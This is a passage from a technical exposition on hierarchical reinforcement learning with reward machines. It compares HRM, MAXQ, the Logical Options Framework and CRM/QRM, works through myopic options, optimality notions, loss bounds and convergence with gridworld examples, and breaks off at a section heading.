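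An exit state includes everything about the environment that affects what happens next, so two exits at the same position can have different continuation values if, for example, the agent arrives at different speeds. Suppose a cart on a straight track starts at rest at position 0, has to reach a flag at position 6 or beyond, and then has to return to position 0 or below. On each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves by its new speed. The cart earns a reward of 1 when it returns, and γ is again 0.9.

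| | Full speed | Braking before the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds on the way out | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| Positions on the way out | 1, 3, 6 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |
| Local objective | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Speeds on the way back | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4 | 0, −1, −2, −3 |
| Total steps | 10 | 8 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387 | 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 |

In both cases the cart triggers the flag event at position 6. At full speed it gets there one step sooner, but then overshoots to position 9 and needs 7 steps to return instead of 4. An option trained to reach the flag will choose full speed. Separate events for different positions would not fix this, because the exits differ only in speed.

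The agent's heading matters in the same way when it moves in two dimensions. In Levina and colleagues' environment, the agent steers a ball around a box and has to touch other moving balls. The agent may need to slow down before touching one ball to be well placed for the next. Options for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, have the same problem with braking.

An exit state can also make the rest of the task impossible. Vaezipoor and colleagues built a small gridworld with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. Both rooms have a blue square, but only one has a red square and only the other has a green one. In each episode the agent must reach either blue then red or blue then green, with equal probability. A myopic policy goes to a blue square without considering which colour comes next, and it succeeds in only 50% of the tasks. In the wrong room the continuation value is 0, because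 the agent can't leave. HRM would train a separate "blue" option for each task, but both would receive the same bonus in either room, so both would head for the closer blue square.

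## Recursive, hierarchical and global optimality

A policy for one stage can be optimal for its own reward and still make the whole task go badly. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defined the terms researchers use for this problem. In MAXQ, the designer splits a task into subtasks that can call one another like subroutines. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a set of allowed actions (which may include other subtasks), and a pseudo-reward, an extra training reward that depends on how the subtask ends. A hierarchical policy consists of one policy for each subtask.

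An HRM option fits this description because it ends when the RM state changes, allows every ordinary action, and has a pseudo-reward that is either the completion bonus r⁺ or the penalty r⁻.

The policies that a learner might aim for are:

- **Globally optimal:** the best among all policies for the task. With a reward machine, this means all policies over the product MDP.
- **Hierarchically optimal:** the best among all policies consistent with the given hierarchy.
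- **Recursively optimal:** each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks below it. The subtask's own reward is the original reward plus the pseudo-reward.

A recursively optimal policy is consistent with the hierarchy, so it cannot beat the hierarchically optimal one, which in turn cannot beat the globally optimal one. If V_rec, V_hier and V* are their expected returns, the total loss splits into two parts:

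V* − V_rec = (V* − V_hier) + (V_hier − V_rec)

The first part is the cost of the hierarchy's restrictions, and the second is the cost of optimising each subtask for its own reward.

### A room with two doors

Dietterich illustrates the second part with a robot that must get from the left room to a goal in the right room. Two doors connect the rooms. The robot can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The Exit subtask ends when the robot leaves the left room, and the GotoGoal subtask ends when it reaches the goal. The pseudo-reward for Exit is 0 at both doors.

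The best policy for Exit takes the shortest way out of the room. But the robot is 2 moves from the goal after the upper door and 6 after the lower one, so the lower door is the wrong choice wherever it is nearer by fewer than 4 moves. Dietterich shades the cells where the locally best action is globally wrong.

The hierarchy allows a better policy, which always leaves by the upper door. MAXQ can represent this policy and its value, but will not learn it, because it is not the best policy for Exit in the shaded cells. Setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would make the recursively optimal policy globally optimal too, but the designer would have to know these values in advance.

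In his experiments, Dietterich gave every successful ending a pseudo-reward of 0 and every other ending a fixed penalty, such as −100. He reports that this worked very well on his test problems. HRM's r⁺ and r⁻ likewise assign one number to success and another to failure.

### Why accept recursive optimality

Dietterich settles for recursive optimality because a subtask can then be solved without reference to the context in which it runs. This makes subtasks easier to share and reuse, and each one can be solved using only part of the environment state.

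Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, which must pick up a passenger at one of four stops and take them to another. The environment has 500 states, which combine 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. A policy for driving to one stop needs only the 25 positions, and can be used for both fetching and delivering the passenger. In his experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than flat Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant variables in this way. Without that simplification, it did no better than an earlier hierarchical method, and sometimes did worse.

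Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, show what a subtask has to leave out to be so simple. They split the value of a choice inside a subtask into a sum, here without discounting:

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the expected reward while the chosen action runs, Q_c is the expected reward from then until the subtask ends, and Q_e is the expected reward after the subtask ends. MAXQ uses only Q_r and Q_c. Q_e can be hard to learn because it may depend on almost every variable in the environment.

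Leaving it out hurt performance in their version of the taxi task, which has two passengers on a 6-by-6 grid. Passengers differ in how much they pay, and the taxi stays where it drops one off. A recursively optimal learner converged to a slightly worse policy than the hierarchically optimal ones because it too often took high-paying passengers to remote places, where the taxi was badly placed for its next job.

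*Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) describes the same trade-off. Hierarchical optimality requires tracking the contexts that can call a subtask, which matters most when the subtask can end in several goal states. Recursive optimality allows more simplification, so researchers generally consider it more scalable.

HRM benefits less from this tradeoff than MAXQ does, because its options take the full environment state as input and leave out only the RM state.

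### Two meanings of "hierarchically optimal"

The phrase "consistent with the given hierarchy" leaves open what the hierarchy includes. If it includes complete inner policies, the learner can only choose which option to run. If the inner policies are free, the learner can also change what the agent does inside each option.

| Work | Inner policies | Best among |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton and colleagues | fixed | ways of choosing among the given options |
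| Saha and colleagues | fixed | ways of choosing among the given options |
| Dietterich, for MAXQ | free | all sets of subtask policies that respect the allowed actions and endings |
| Marthi and colleagues | free where the program leaves a choice | all ways of completing a partly written program |
| Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan | free | all policies that the task decomposition allows |

The last row refers to *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2007) learn policies at several levels at once. Saha and colleagues cite this work when they call a policy hierarchically optimal "with respect to the given option policies", although that is a weaker property. Dietterich defines the term for MAXQ, where the subtask policies are still to be learned, but also applies it to the result that Sutton and colleagues proved for a fixed set of options.

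The two meanings of hierarchical optimality give different optimal returns in the example with two coffee stations. Once HRM has trained its coffee option to go to station A, the best high-level policy has a return of 0.229, which is hierarchically optimal for those fixed options. If the inner policies can also change, the hierarchically optimal return is 0.387, which is also the global optimum. A proof that an algorithm is hierarchically optimal for fixed options therefore does not rule out myopic options.

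### What HRM's structure can represent

The coffee example is not a special case. With free inner policies, HRM's hierarchy can reproduce a globally optimal policy for any reward machine, as long as every non-terminal RM state has at least one option. Take a globally optimal policy π* that picks one action for each pair (s, u) in the product MDP, and proceed as follows:

1. For each RM state u, write down the rule that π* follows while the machine is in u. This rule depends only on the environment state s.
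2. Use this rule as the inner policy of every option that starts in u.
3. Run HRM as usual. An option that starts in u ends as soon as the machine leaves u, so the option in control always carries the rule for the current RM state.

The agent then takes the action π*(s, u) at every step, whichever options the high-level policy picks, so it earns the same return as π*.

This works because neither restriction that Dietterich identifies in MAXQ has any effect here. A MAXQ subtask may allow only some actions, while an HRM option allows all of them. A MAXQ policy must also keep running a subtask until it reaches an end state. HRM requires this too, but its options end only when the RM state changes, which is exactly when the inner policy can switch to a different rule.

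Removing the self-loop options does not exclude the optimum either. If the best behaviour in some RM state is to wait, the inner policy of any other option that starts there can wait. The exception is an RM state whose only transition is a self-loop, because it would have no options left.

Two earlier constructions use the same idea. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe QRM, which learns over the product MDP, as training one option per automaton state, with each option's policy picking the action that "appears globally best". *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) divides an environment's states into blocks and uses options that end when the agent enters a new block. A set with one such option for each pair of previous and current block "can be fully treated as a policy" for the original environment.

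One objection is that the construction makes the options' names meaningless, because "get coffee" and "get mail" would have the same inner policy in state u₀ of the coffee-and-mail machine. This is easy to avoid in the office gridworld, where moves are deterministic. From any position, the globally optimal route leads first to either coffee or mail. The high-level policy can pick the matching option, and that option can follow the optimal route. From positions where the high-level policy doesn't pick it, an option can head for its own event.

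If moves are random, tying each option to its own event can reduce the agent's return. An agent on its way to the mail room might slip into a cell from which it would be better to get the coffee first, but an option committed to reaching the mail will carry on to the mail room. Liu and Jing treat this loss from commitment separately from the loss in the learned policy. In HRM, it also comes from the training reward, which the mail option receives only for reaching the mail, even though the hierarchy itself would let the option turn back.

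For HRM with free inner policies, V_hier therefore equals V*, so the first part of the loss is zero and the whole loss comes from the local reward. A different reward could remove it without changing the options' starting and ending rules.

### When shared options exclude the optimum

The construction needs a separate inner policy for each RM state. Some methods save memory and training time by using one policy in several RM states. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, for example, store one policy for each formula that labels a transition, so all transitions labelled "coffee" share one policy. The 2018 baselines similarly have one option for each event.

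Suppose a straight corridor has a reception in the middle. A coffee station lies 4 steps to the west, with the west office 1 step beyond it, and the east side is the mirror image. The agent starts at reception. It must bring coffee to the west office, return to reception, and then bring coffee to the east office. The agent therefore has to fetch coffee in two different RM states, starting from reception both times. The best policy goes west the first time and east the second.

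| Station used for the west office | Station used for the east office | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| west | east | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |
| west | west | 5 + 5 + 13 = 23 |
| east | east | 13 + 5 + 5 = 23 |
| east | west | 13 + 5 + 13 = 31 |

A shared coffee policy takes only the agent's position as input, so it can go west on one visit to reception and east on the other only by chance. If it always goes the same way, the task takes 23 steps. If it goes west with probability p, it goes the right way on both visits with probability p(1 − p), at most a quarter. Changing the training reward cannot fix this, because the hierarchy does not contain the 15-step policy.

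The high-level policy cannot make the agent act optimally if coffee is the only option available, as in the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues and in the 2018 baseline HRL-RM. With the other baseline, HRL, the agent can still act optimally because every option is always available. It can choose "west office" at the start and pick up coffee at the station on the way. In this corridor, using the reward machine to remove seemingly useless options therefore also removes the optimal policy.

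HRM has separate coffee options for the two RM states, so it can represent the 15-step policy, but its training does not favor that policy because both stations are 4 steps from reception and give the same bonus. Every row of the table is therefore recursively optimal, and the result depends on how the options break ties. Dietterich points out this problem for MAXQ, where equally good policies for one subtask can lead to different results at the level above. His proof that the basic version of the algorithm converges to a single policy requires a fixed order of actions for breaking ties. If such an order puts west before east in the coffee task, both coffee options go west and the task takes 23 steps.

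In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote that hierarchical methods cannot guarantee optimal policies because a hierarchy constrains the policies an agent can follow. Since designers choose the hierarchy independently of the reward function, it may "prune optimal policies". This explanation is correct for HRL-RM in the corridor, but not for their own example of an agent that gets its coffee from the wrong station. That task needs coffee in only one RM state, so the hierarchy would allow a coffee option that went to the better station. The agent goes to the wrong station because of the local reward, which they also mention when they describe the baselines.

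The explanation does not apply to HRM, a later method. HRM builds its options from the reward machine, so its hierarchy depends on the reward, and the optimal policy remains available, but HRM still fails to learn it.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also say that their hierarchical method is generally suboptimal because the agent cannot choose single actions as options. This matters when the inner policies are fixed. Sutton and colleagues showed that adding every action as a one-step option makes the best high-level policy globally optimal. If the inner policies were free to vary, omitting one-step options would do no harm by itself, but sharing policies could still exclude the optimum.

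### How fast the high-level policy converges

The convergence result of Saha and colleagues, from October 2026, concerns hierarchical optimality in the fixed sense. Its measure of success is the average reward per step:

lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) · E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

With discounting, each exact update of all the option values shrinks their error by at least a fixed factor. A single update may not shrink the error without discounting, but Saha and colleagues prove that a sequence of J updates shrinks it by a fixed factor, for some J no larger than the number of state-option pairs. Their algorithms therefore look J steps ahead. One version updates an option's value from complete runs of the option, and the other from single actions inside it.

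The error measure is the span, which is half the difference between the largest and smallest errors in the table. It ignores any constant added to all the values, because that doesn't change which option looks best. The 1/k rate applies to the expected square of the span, up to logarithmic factors. The error therefore falls roughly as 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many iterations.

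For a task with a reward machine, the bound depends explicitly on the number of RM states, logarithmically when the algorithm learns from single actions and linearly when it learns from complete options. A larger machine can also slow learning indirectly, by changing J and the factor by which the error shrinks.

The proof assumes that every way of choosing options eventually settles into a single recurring set of states. Options may take arbitrarily long, as long as the expected square of their duration is bounded. This suits reward machines, because there is usually no fixed limit on how long an agent may take to trigger a transition. Each iteration updates every state-option pair at once, whereas an agent learning in a real environment can update only the pairs it has data for.

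*Hierarchical Average-Reward* (2024) notes that earlier convergence results for options in this setting assume the option policies are given before learning starts, and the new result does too. HRM normally trains its inner policies and its high-level policy together, so the new rate applies to the high-level policy only after the inner policies have stopped changing.

The experiments do not test for myopic options either. In the office gridworld, Saha and colleagues use four options, one for the mail room, one for the office and one for each coffee station. The high-level policy can therefore choose between the coffee stations, which it could not do with one option per RM transition. They also measure the distance to the best values achievable with the given options, and this distance can shrink to zero even if the options are poor.

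Saha and colleagues state that global optimality requires options to be optimal for their subtasks. This requirement fails for HRM's local reward but makes more sense if the subtask's reward includes the value of the exit state. Suppose the agent starts again from the same place after each delivery. The best policy then earns a reward of 1 every 10 steps, so we subtract 0.1 for each step to account for the reward the agent could have earned elsewhere. Going to station A takes 3 steps, which subtracts 0.3, and the 12 steps from there to the office subtract 1.2 from the delivery reward of 1, so the total is −0.5. Going to station B subtracts 0.5, and the remaining 5 steps subtract another 0.5 from the same reward, so the total is 0. An option trained on these totals would go to B, which is optimal both for its subtask and for the task as a whole.

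## When separate training loses little or nothing

The coffee option loses 0.159 because station A is a much worse place to start the walk to the office than station B. If the two stations were about equally far from the office, the option could still go to the wrong one, but it would lose little. The difference in continuation value between the exit states therefore limits the loss.

### A bound on the loss

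The following bound is a new derivation, not a published result. It concerns a single RM state u with one useful transition, and it assumes that:

- the machine outputs 0 until the transition fires, and then the same reward r at every exit state;
- any other way of leaving u ends the episode with a reward of 0, and r⁻ is 0;
- r + γV* is at least 0 at every exit state, so finishing the stage is never worse than stalling;
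- the agent acts optimally once the transition has fired.

Let m be the lowest continuation value of any exit state, and let Δ be the highest such value minus m. For an inner policy π, let D(π) = E[γ^(T−1)], where T is the step on which the transition fires and an episode without success counts as 0. HRM's local objective is a positive constant times D(π), so the locally best policy, π_loc, maximizes D. Let π* be the inner policy that is best for the whole task.

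1. The return of π* is at most D(π*) · (r + γm + γΔ), because no exit state is worth more than m + Δ.
2. The return of π_loc is at least D(π_loc) · (r + γm), because no exit state is worth less than m.
3. D(π_loc) is at least D(π*), so the return of π_loc is also at least D(π*) · (r + γm).
4. Subtracting the third line from the first gives a loss of at most γΔ · D(π*), which is at most γΔ.

In the coffee example, the continuation values are 0.656 and 0.314, so Δ ≈ 0.342 and the bound is 0.9 · 0.342 ≈ 0.308. The actual loss is about 0.159, roughly half the bound, for two reasons. The best policy needs five steps to reach its coffee, which reduces the bound to 0.308 · 0.656 ≈ 0.202. The myopic option also reaches its coffee two steps sooner, which reduces the loss by another 0.043.

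The simple bound γΔ can't be lowered without further assumptions. If the agent is one step from each of two coffee stations, the option scores 1 for reaching either, and it loses exactly γΔ if it chooses the worse one.

The third assumption matters when a task contains penalties. If every exit state led to the same unavoidable penalty, Δ would be 0, but an option that reached an exit quickly would do worse than one that never reached an exit.

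For a chain of n transitions, let Δᵢ be the difference for the exit states of transition i. The first option loses at most γΔ₁ if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The later options add losses of their own, but these start at least one step later, so the first state counts them at no more than γ times their size. Repeating the argument for each stage gives

total loss ≤ γΔ₁ + γ²Δ₂ + … + γⁿΔₙ

This sum can be too large to be informative. In the corridor with a coffee station and an office at each end, only the two coffee transitions have more than one exit state. The continuation values differ by 0.199 after the first coffee (0.349 and 0.150) and by 0.570 after the second (1 and 0.430). The coffee transitions are the first and fourth of five, so the bound is 0.9 · 0.199 + 0.9⁴ · 0.570 ≈ 0.55, which is larger than the best possible return of 0.229.

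Counting the minimum steps each stage needs tightens the bound. The agent takes at least 4 steps to reach the first coffee and at least 14 to reach the second, so the weights fall to 0.9⁴ and 0.9¹⁴ and the bound falls to 0.261. The actual loss is 0.186 if both coffee options take the agent to the wrong station. The bound is more useful for finding the transitions that can cause a loss than for predicting its size.

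### Where the loss disappears

A transition with a single exit state has Δ = 0. In the office gridworld, the environment state is just the agent's position, and the mail room, the office and the four marked spots occupy one cell each. HRM therefore loses nothing on delivering mail or patrolling, and only the other two office tasks, which involve coffee, are at risk. If the agent can enter a cell at different speeds, that one cell can contain several exit states, so Δ may not be 0.

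Δ is also 0 if all the exit states have the same continuation value, as on the last transition of a task. This would also happen on the coffee transition if every station were equally far from the office, or if a lift carried the agent to the same spot after each pickup.

The loss can also be zero when Δ is large. If the exit state that the agent can reach soonest also has the highest continuation value, the policy that finishes the subtask fastest is also the best one for the whole task. This is true for an agent that starts nearer to station B. It is very nearly true for a running robot that has to pass a row of points in one direction, the task in which HRM did best.

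In *Abstraction-Refinement for Hierarchical Probabilistic Models*, Junges and Spaan (2022) use a similar condition to verify probabilistic systems. They divide the states of an MDP into parts, each with one entry state, and solve each part separately. They prove that the locally best policies belong to a globally best one if every part either has a single successor state or offers no choice of actions. The method then replaces one large problem with many small ones and a summary problem with one state per part. They call the assumption "restrictive, but not unreasonable", since a finished task may have no influence on later ones.

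They also allow parts with two successors, one for success and one for failure. If the whole system clearly needs success, each part can maximise its probability of success.

However, their result concerns total reward without discounting. When every policy is certain to reach the same successor, the rewards that follow add the same amount to each policy's total, so they can't affect the choice among policies. With discounting, a slower policy delays those rewards, which changes how much they add to its total.

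### The Logical Options Framework

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) builds in the single exit state by requiring each subgoal, an event that the agent has to bring about, to be true in only one environment state. The designer writes the task as a temporal logic formula, which software translates into an automaton.

The agent learns one option per subgoal. Each option trains on the environment's own costs, such as 1 for each step and 1,000 for hitting an obstacle, with no bonus for completion, and ends only at its subgoal. A high-level policy then selects the next subgoal based on the agent's position and the automaton state.

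The options are the same in every automaton state, and this kind of sharing ruled out the best policy in the corridor. Under the one-state rule, however, each coffee station would be a subgoal with its own option, and the high-level policy would choose between them.

Araki and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the result earns the same expected return as the best policy over the full product of environment and automaton, and always completes the task. Their appendix gives two numbered conditions:

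- **Condition B.1:** an option's optimal policy is the same as the best policy for reaching its subgoal state s_g. In terms of values, V(s | s_g) > V(s | s′) for every state s and every s′ other than s_g, where V(s | x) is the best return from s for a policy that has to reach x.
- **Condition B.3:** the best high-level policy is the same as the best high-level policy for reaching the automaton's goal state. The corresponding inequality has to hold for every combination of environment and automaton states.

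The setting also assumes that the agent can get from any environment state to any other, and that it can reach the automaton's goal from every automaton state through subgoals alone. The agent knows from the start whether events outside its control, such as a cancelled delivery, will occur. The reward for each step is the environment's reward multiplied by a positive weight that depends only on the automaton state.

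Designers can meet both numbered conditions by making every reward negative but finite and ending an episode only at the goal. Without discounting, a policy that never reaches the goal then has a return of minus infinity, so the best policy always reaches it.

These two conditions guarantee that an option reaches its subgoal, but not that it stops somewhere good for the next stage. An option that walked to the nearest of several coffee stations would arrive every time, even if another station were a better place to start the next stage. The one-state rule, which is in the definition of a subgoal and not among the numbered conditions, prevents this by making the next option start from the same state whichever route the previous one took. The proof can then treat the return as a "positive linear combination" of the options' rewards, which is highest when each option's reward is highest.

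That step also requires γ = 1, although the theorem is stated for a general discount factor. With discounting, the weight on the second option's reward depends on how long the first option took. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can reach its subgoal either in one step with a reward of −1 or in two steps with a reward of −0.6 each. One more step, with a reward of −3, then completes the task. Every other move, including standing still, has a reward of −0.6, so never finishing would give a discounted return of about −6, and both conditions hold.

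| | One-step route | Two-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the option | −1 | −0.6 − 0.54 = −1.14 |
| Return for the whole task | −1 − 0.9 · 3 = −3.70 | −1.14 − 0.81 · 3 = −3.57 |

The option takes the one-step route, while the best policy over the product takes the other route because it postpones the large cost. If every step cost the same, the quickest route would be best at both levels. Araki and colleagues set γ to 1 in their experiments, and with that setting the theorem's argument is sound in this respect.

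The high-level policy must also choose well among the options. In the experiments, a greedy agent always headed for the subgoal that was easiest to reach. On tasks such as "deliver package a or b, then c", it settled at a lower return than the agent that planned ahead with the same kind of options.

The one-state rule cannot hold in a continuous space, where an agent almost never reaches the same state twice. For a simulated two-link arm, Araki and colleagues made each subgoal a small sphere and ignored the arm's velocity inside it. QRM, which learns over the product, eventually earned a higher return but needed roughly ten times as much training. They attribute the higher return to the broken rule, since QRM can learn to swing through one subgoal toward the next.

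This is plausible, but the comparison has two weaknesses. It used one trained policy per task, and it trained the options on distance to their subgoal but scored the results with a time penalty. That mismatch could explain part of the gap.

### A completion bonus of the wrong size

The size of the bonus that HRM's options receive can matter even when a transition has only one exit state. This cannot happen under the first bound's assumption that the agent receives no rewards or penalties on the way to the exit state. Suppose instead that an agent with γ = 0.9 can reach the exit state in 3 steps with a penalty of 0.05 each, or in 6 steps with no penalty. Suppose also that the rest of the task is worth γV* = 0.2 when the transition fires.

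| | 3-step route | 6-step route |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted cost of the steps | 0.05 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ 0.136 | 0 |
| Discount on the final step | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590 |
| Local score with r⁺ = 1 | 0.675 | 0.590 |
| Return for the whole task | 0.027 | 0.118 |

The option takes the short route and loses more than three quarters of the possible return. A bonus of 1 overstates the value of what comes next, so the option gives up too much reward to get there early.

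The agent takes the short route whenever the bonus exceeds about 0.617, so a small bonus can also lead to the wrong choice. If the rest of the task were worth 0.8, the short route would be better, but a bonus of 0.2 would make the agent take the long one.

The earlier argument extends to this case. With a single exit state and an option that always succeeds, the loss is at most the difference between r⁺ and γV*, multiplied by the difference between the two routes' discounts. The bound here is 0.8 · 0.220 ≈ 0.176, and the actual loss is 0.092.

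A constant bonus can be exactly right when there is only one exit state, but not when there are several with different values. Even with one exit state, the correct constant, γV*, depends on the rest of the task, so a designer who fixes one r⁺ for all options will usually get it wrong. HRM's default of 1 did no harm in the office gridworld because steps there carry no penalty, so any positive bonus leads to the same policy.

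Removing the discount also removes the problem if the option is certain to succeed. With γ = 1, the free route is better by 0.15 whatever the size of the bonus. If the option might fail, the bonus size matters again, because the agent has to weigh the lower reward along a safer route against the value of succeeding.

### Commitment to a chosen option

Both bounds assume the agent has only one useful transition to aim for. When there are several, the agent can also lose by sticking to its choice after circumstances change.

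Suppose a robot has to bring coffee and mail to an office. Along a straight corridor, the mail room is at position 0, the coffee station at 5 and the office at 6. The robot starts at 8. The coffee is on the way to the mail, so the high-level policy chooses the coffee option. Very occasionally, someone moves the robot to position 1, beside the mail room.

| From position 1 | Keep heading for coffee | Switch to mail |
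|---|---|---|
| First item | 4 steps | 1 step |
| Second item | 5 steps | 5 steps |
| Office | 6 steps | 1 step |
| Total | 15 steps | 7 steps |
| Return | 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.229 | 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531 |

The RM state has not changed, so the coffee option keeps running and the robot walks away from the mail. Every event here has a single exit state, and each option is optimal for its own transition. The high-level policy also chose correctly, because it could not have known that someone would move the robot.

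If moves are deterministic, steps carry no penalty and every transition has one exit state, committing to a subtask is harmless. If it were ever worth switching to coffee halfway to the mail room, going for the coffee from the start would be at least as good, because the direct route cannot be longer than the one with a detour.

The theorem of Araki and colleagues therefore needs another restriction. Its proof allows random moves, but it covers only the choice of each option at the start, not a change of plan halfway through. A policy over the full product can change direction at any step.

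Liu and Jing split this loss into two parts. The first comes from waiting for each option to end when the agent uses its trained policies. The second comes from training the high-level policy on the assumption that the agent would wait. Retraining helps only if the agent may also choose again at every step. In their small gridworld, a retrained agent that still has to finish each subtask earns −14, worse than the original −12, because it makes choices that are good only if it can revise them.

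Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy like HRM's, choosing the subtask again at every step never lowers the return, provided that the subtask policies stay fixed and the high-level policy was optimal for the way it ran before. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies because intermediate subtasks may have their own rewards.

The losses were large in their tests on a grid of four rooms. The agents had eight learned options, and one third of their possible moves led to a randomly chosen neighbouring cell. Agents that committed to each option took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they chose again at every step, and agents trained to do this took 16.8. When moves could also throw the agent to any free cell, with the same probability, the averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. However, more randomness did not always increase the benefit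 of choosing at every step.

A more selective remedy is to interrupt an option only when continuing is worth less than choosing again. This is useful in robotics, where engineers often already have controllers for the subtasks and need a good way to switch among them, as Sutton, Singh and colleagues point out in *Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*. Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that such interruptions improve on a fixed high-level policy. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends the result to average reward per step, where the interrupted policy is never worse than the original.

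HRM can't simply add this rule. It updates an option's value only for the state in which the option started, so it may have no reliable estimate for a state reached partway through the option. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* notes that interruption requires an algorithm that learns from the individual steps inside an option.

The guarantee also applies only to exact values. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) gives an example in which an option is worth 3/4 but an unlucky start leaves its estimate at 0. Because of this estimate, the agent keeps running a different option and never collects the experience that would correct it. In the corridor, a robot that had always fetched coffee first could likewise fail to switch at position 1, because it had never learned the value of fetching the mail from there.

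## Learning over the product of environment and machine

Flat learning, which trains one policy over the product MDP, avoids both the loss from commitment and the loss from myopic options, at least when the agent stores its estimates in a table. Its main weakness is that it learns slowly, but the agent can use the reward machine to learn faster without losing the optimal policy.

### Q-learning on pairs of states

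The simplest method keeps one table entry for each combination of environment state s, RM state u and action a. It uses the usual Q-learning update with the pair (s, u) in place of s, so the standard convergence theorem, proved by Watkins and Dayan in 1992, applies. The theorem assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, that the rewards are bounded, and that the learning rates α₁, α₂, … for each table entry add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The infinite sum lets the estimate move as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares lets random variation average out. A rate of 1/n on the n-th update meets both learning-rate conditions.

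Experimenters often ignore the second condition. In their later gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues keep α at 0.5 throughout. This does no harm in the office, where moves are deterministic and there is no random variation to average out.

The requirement to try every action in every state infinitely often is harder to meet. In the coffee task, the agent has to try all 4 actions at 108 positions, both with and without coffee, which makes 864 combinations. It can try the half that involve coffee only after it has found coffee in that episode.

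### Learning from what would have happened

CRM, short for "counterfactual experiences for reward machines", removes much of this burden. It reuses each step for every RM state, as HRM does, but to train a single policy over the product. For each RM state ū in U it computes the reward r̄ = δᵣ(ū)(s, a, s′) and the next RM state ū′ = δᵤ(ū, L(s, a, s′)), and then applies the usual update:

q(s, ū, a) ← q(s, ū, a) + α · [ r̄ + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, ū′, a′) − q(s, ū, a) ]

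The target is r̄ alone if the environment ends the episode or ū′ is terminal.

Suppose an agent without coffee steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4).

| RM state | Next RM state | Reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, the actual state | u₀ | 0 | 0.9 · max q at ((4, 4), u₀) |
| u₁, counterfactual | delivered | 1 | 1 |

Plain Q-learning makes only the first of these updates, so it learns that the office is a poor place to look for coffee. CRM also learns how to finish the delivery, so the agent may already know part of the way to the office when it finds coffee.

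Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy, as long as the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The proof is short:

1. In the product MDP, the probability of moving from (s, ū) to (s′, ū′) under action a is p(s′ | s, a), because s′ determines ū′.
2. The environment drew the observed s′ from p(s′ | s, a), whatever RM state the agent was in.
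3. Each counterfactual experience is therefore a correct random sample from the product MDP, and the proof by Watkins and Dayan applies to it.

It doesn't matter that the agent was never in most of these states. Watkins and Dayan note that the experiences need not form a continuous sequence, so an update can apply to a different state from the one where the previous step ended.

CRM also makes the visiting condition easier to meet. Each time the agent takes action a in environment state s, it updates the entry (s, ū, a) for every RM state ū. The agent therefore only needs to try each of the 432 combinations of position and action infinitely often, and it doesn't matter whether it has coffee when it does.

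### When counterfactual experiences are wrong

The second step of the proof assumes that the RM state does not affect how the environment behaves. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, study tasks in which this is false. In one, a simulated patient's symptom level rises by 1 with probability 0.75 on each step until the agent has visited certain gene sites in the right order, after which the level falls by 1 with the same probability. An automaton tracks the visits, so its state determines which rule applies.

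A step taken before the switch does not represent what happens after it, so Corazza and colleagues update only the automaton states that share the current rule. This preserves convergence if the automaton is correct. But their agent has to infer the automaton from experience, and while the inferred automaton is wrong, some updates can use samples from the wrong rule.

A more common problem arises when finishing a subtask changes the environment. Levina and colleagues describe an agent that collects boxes, each of which disappears from its cell when picked up. If the agent later crosses the empty cell, the labelling function returns no event. CRM would then wrongly treat the cell as empty for an agent still looking for that box. In this case the agent can safely update only the RM states that come after the pickup.

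The error matters if the environment state is just the agent's position. If the state also records which boxes remain, the false updates go to impossible combinations, such as a missing box that is still marked uncollected in the machine state, and the agent never uses those entries. Recording the boxes makes the environment state larger.

### QRM: one Q-function for each RM state

Toro Icarte and colleagues first introduced this way of reusing experience in 2018, in a method called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps a separate Q-function q_u for each RM state u, and updates all of them after every step:

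q_u(s, a) ← q_u(s, a) + α · [ δᵣ(u)(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of q_u′(s′, a′) − q_u(s, a) ]

Here u′ is the state the machine would enter from u. In the tabular case, QRM and CRM are the same algorithm, because splitting CRM's table by RM state gives QRM's tables. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove convergence by noting that each QRM update is a Q-learning update on the product MDP and that an agent that sometimes acts at random keeps trying every state-action pair.

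Like HRM, QRM splits a task into stages. For the coffee-and-mail machine, QRM learns four policies, one for each non-terminal RM state, while HRM has five options after pruning. QRM doesn't need a high-level policy because its policy for u₀ chooses between coffee and mail at every step. Toro Icarte and colleagues stress that QRM's decomposition "does not prune optimal policies".

HRM is therefore myopic because its target stops at the bonus, while QRM's target includes q_u′, and not because it splits the task. But including q_u′ makes QRM's stages less independent. Its policy for fetching coffee depends on where the coffee has to go, so the agent may have to relearn that policy if the destination changes.

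### Both updates at the two coffee stations

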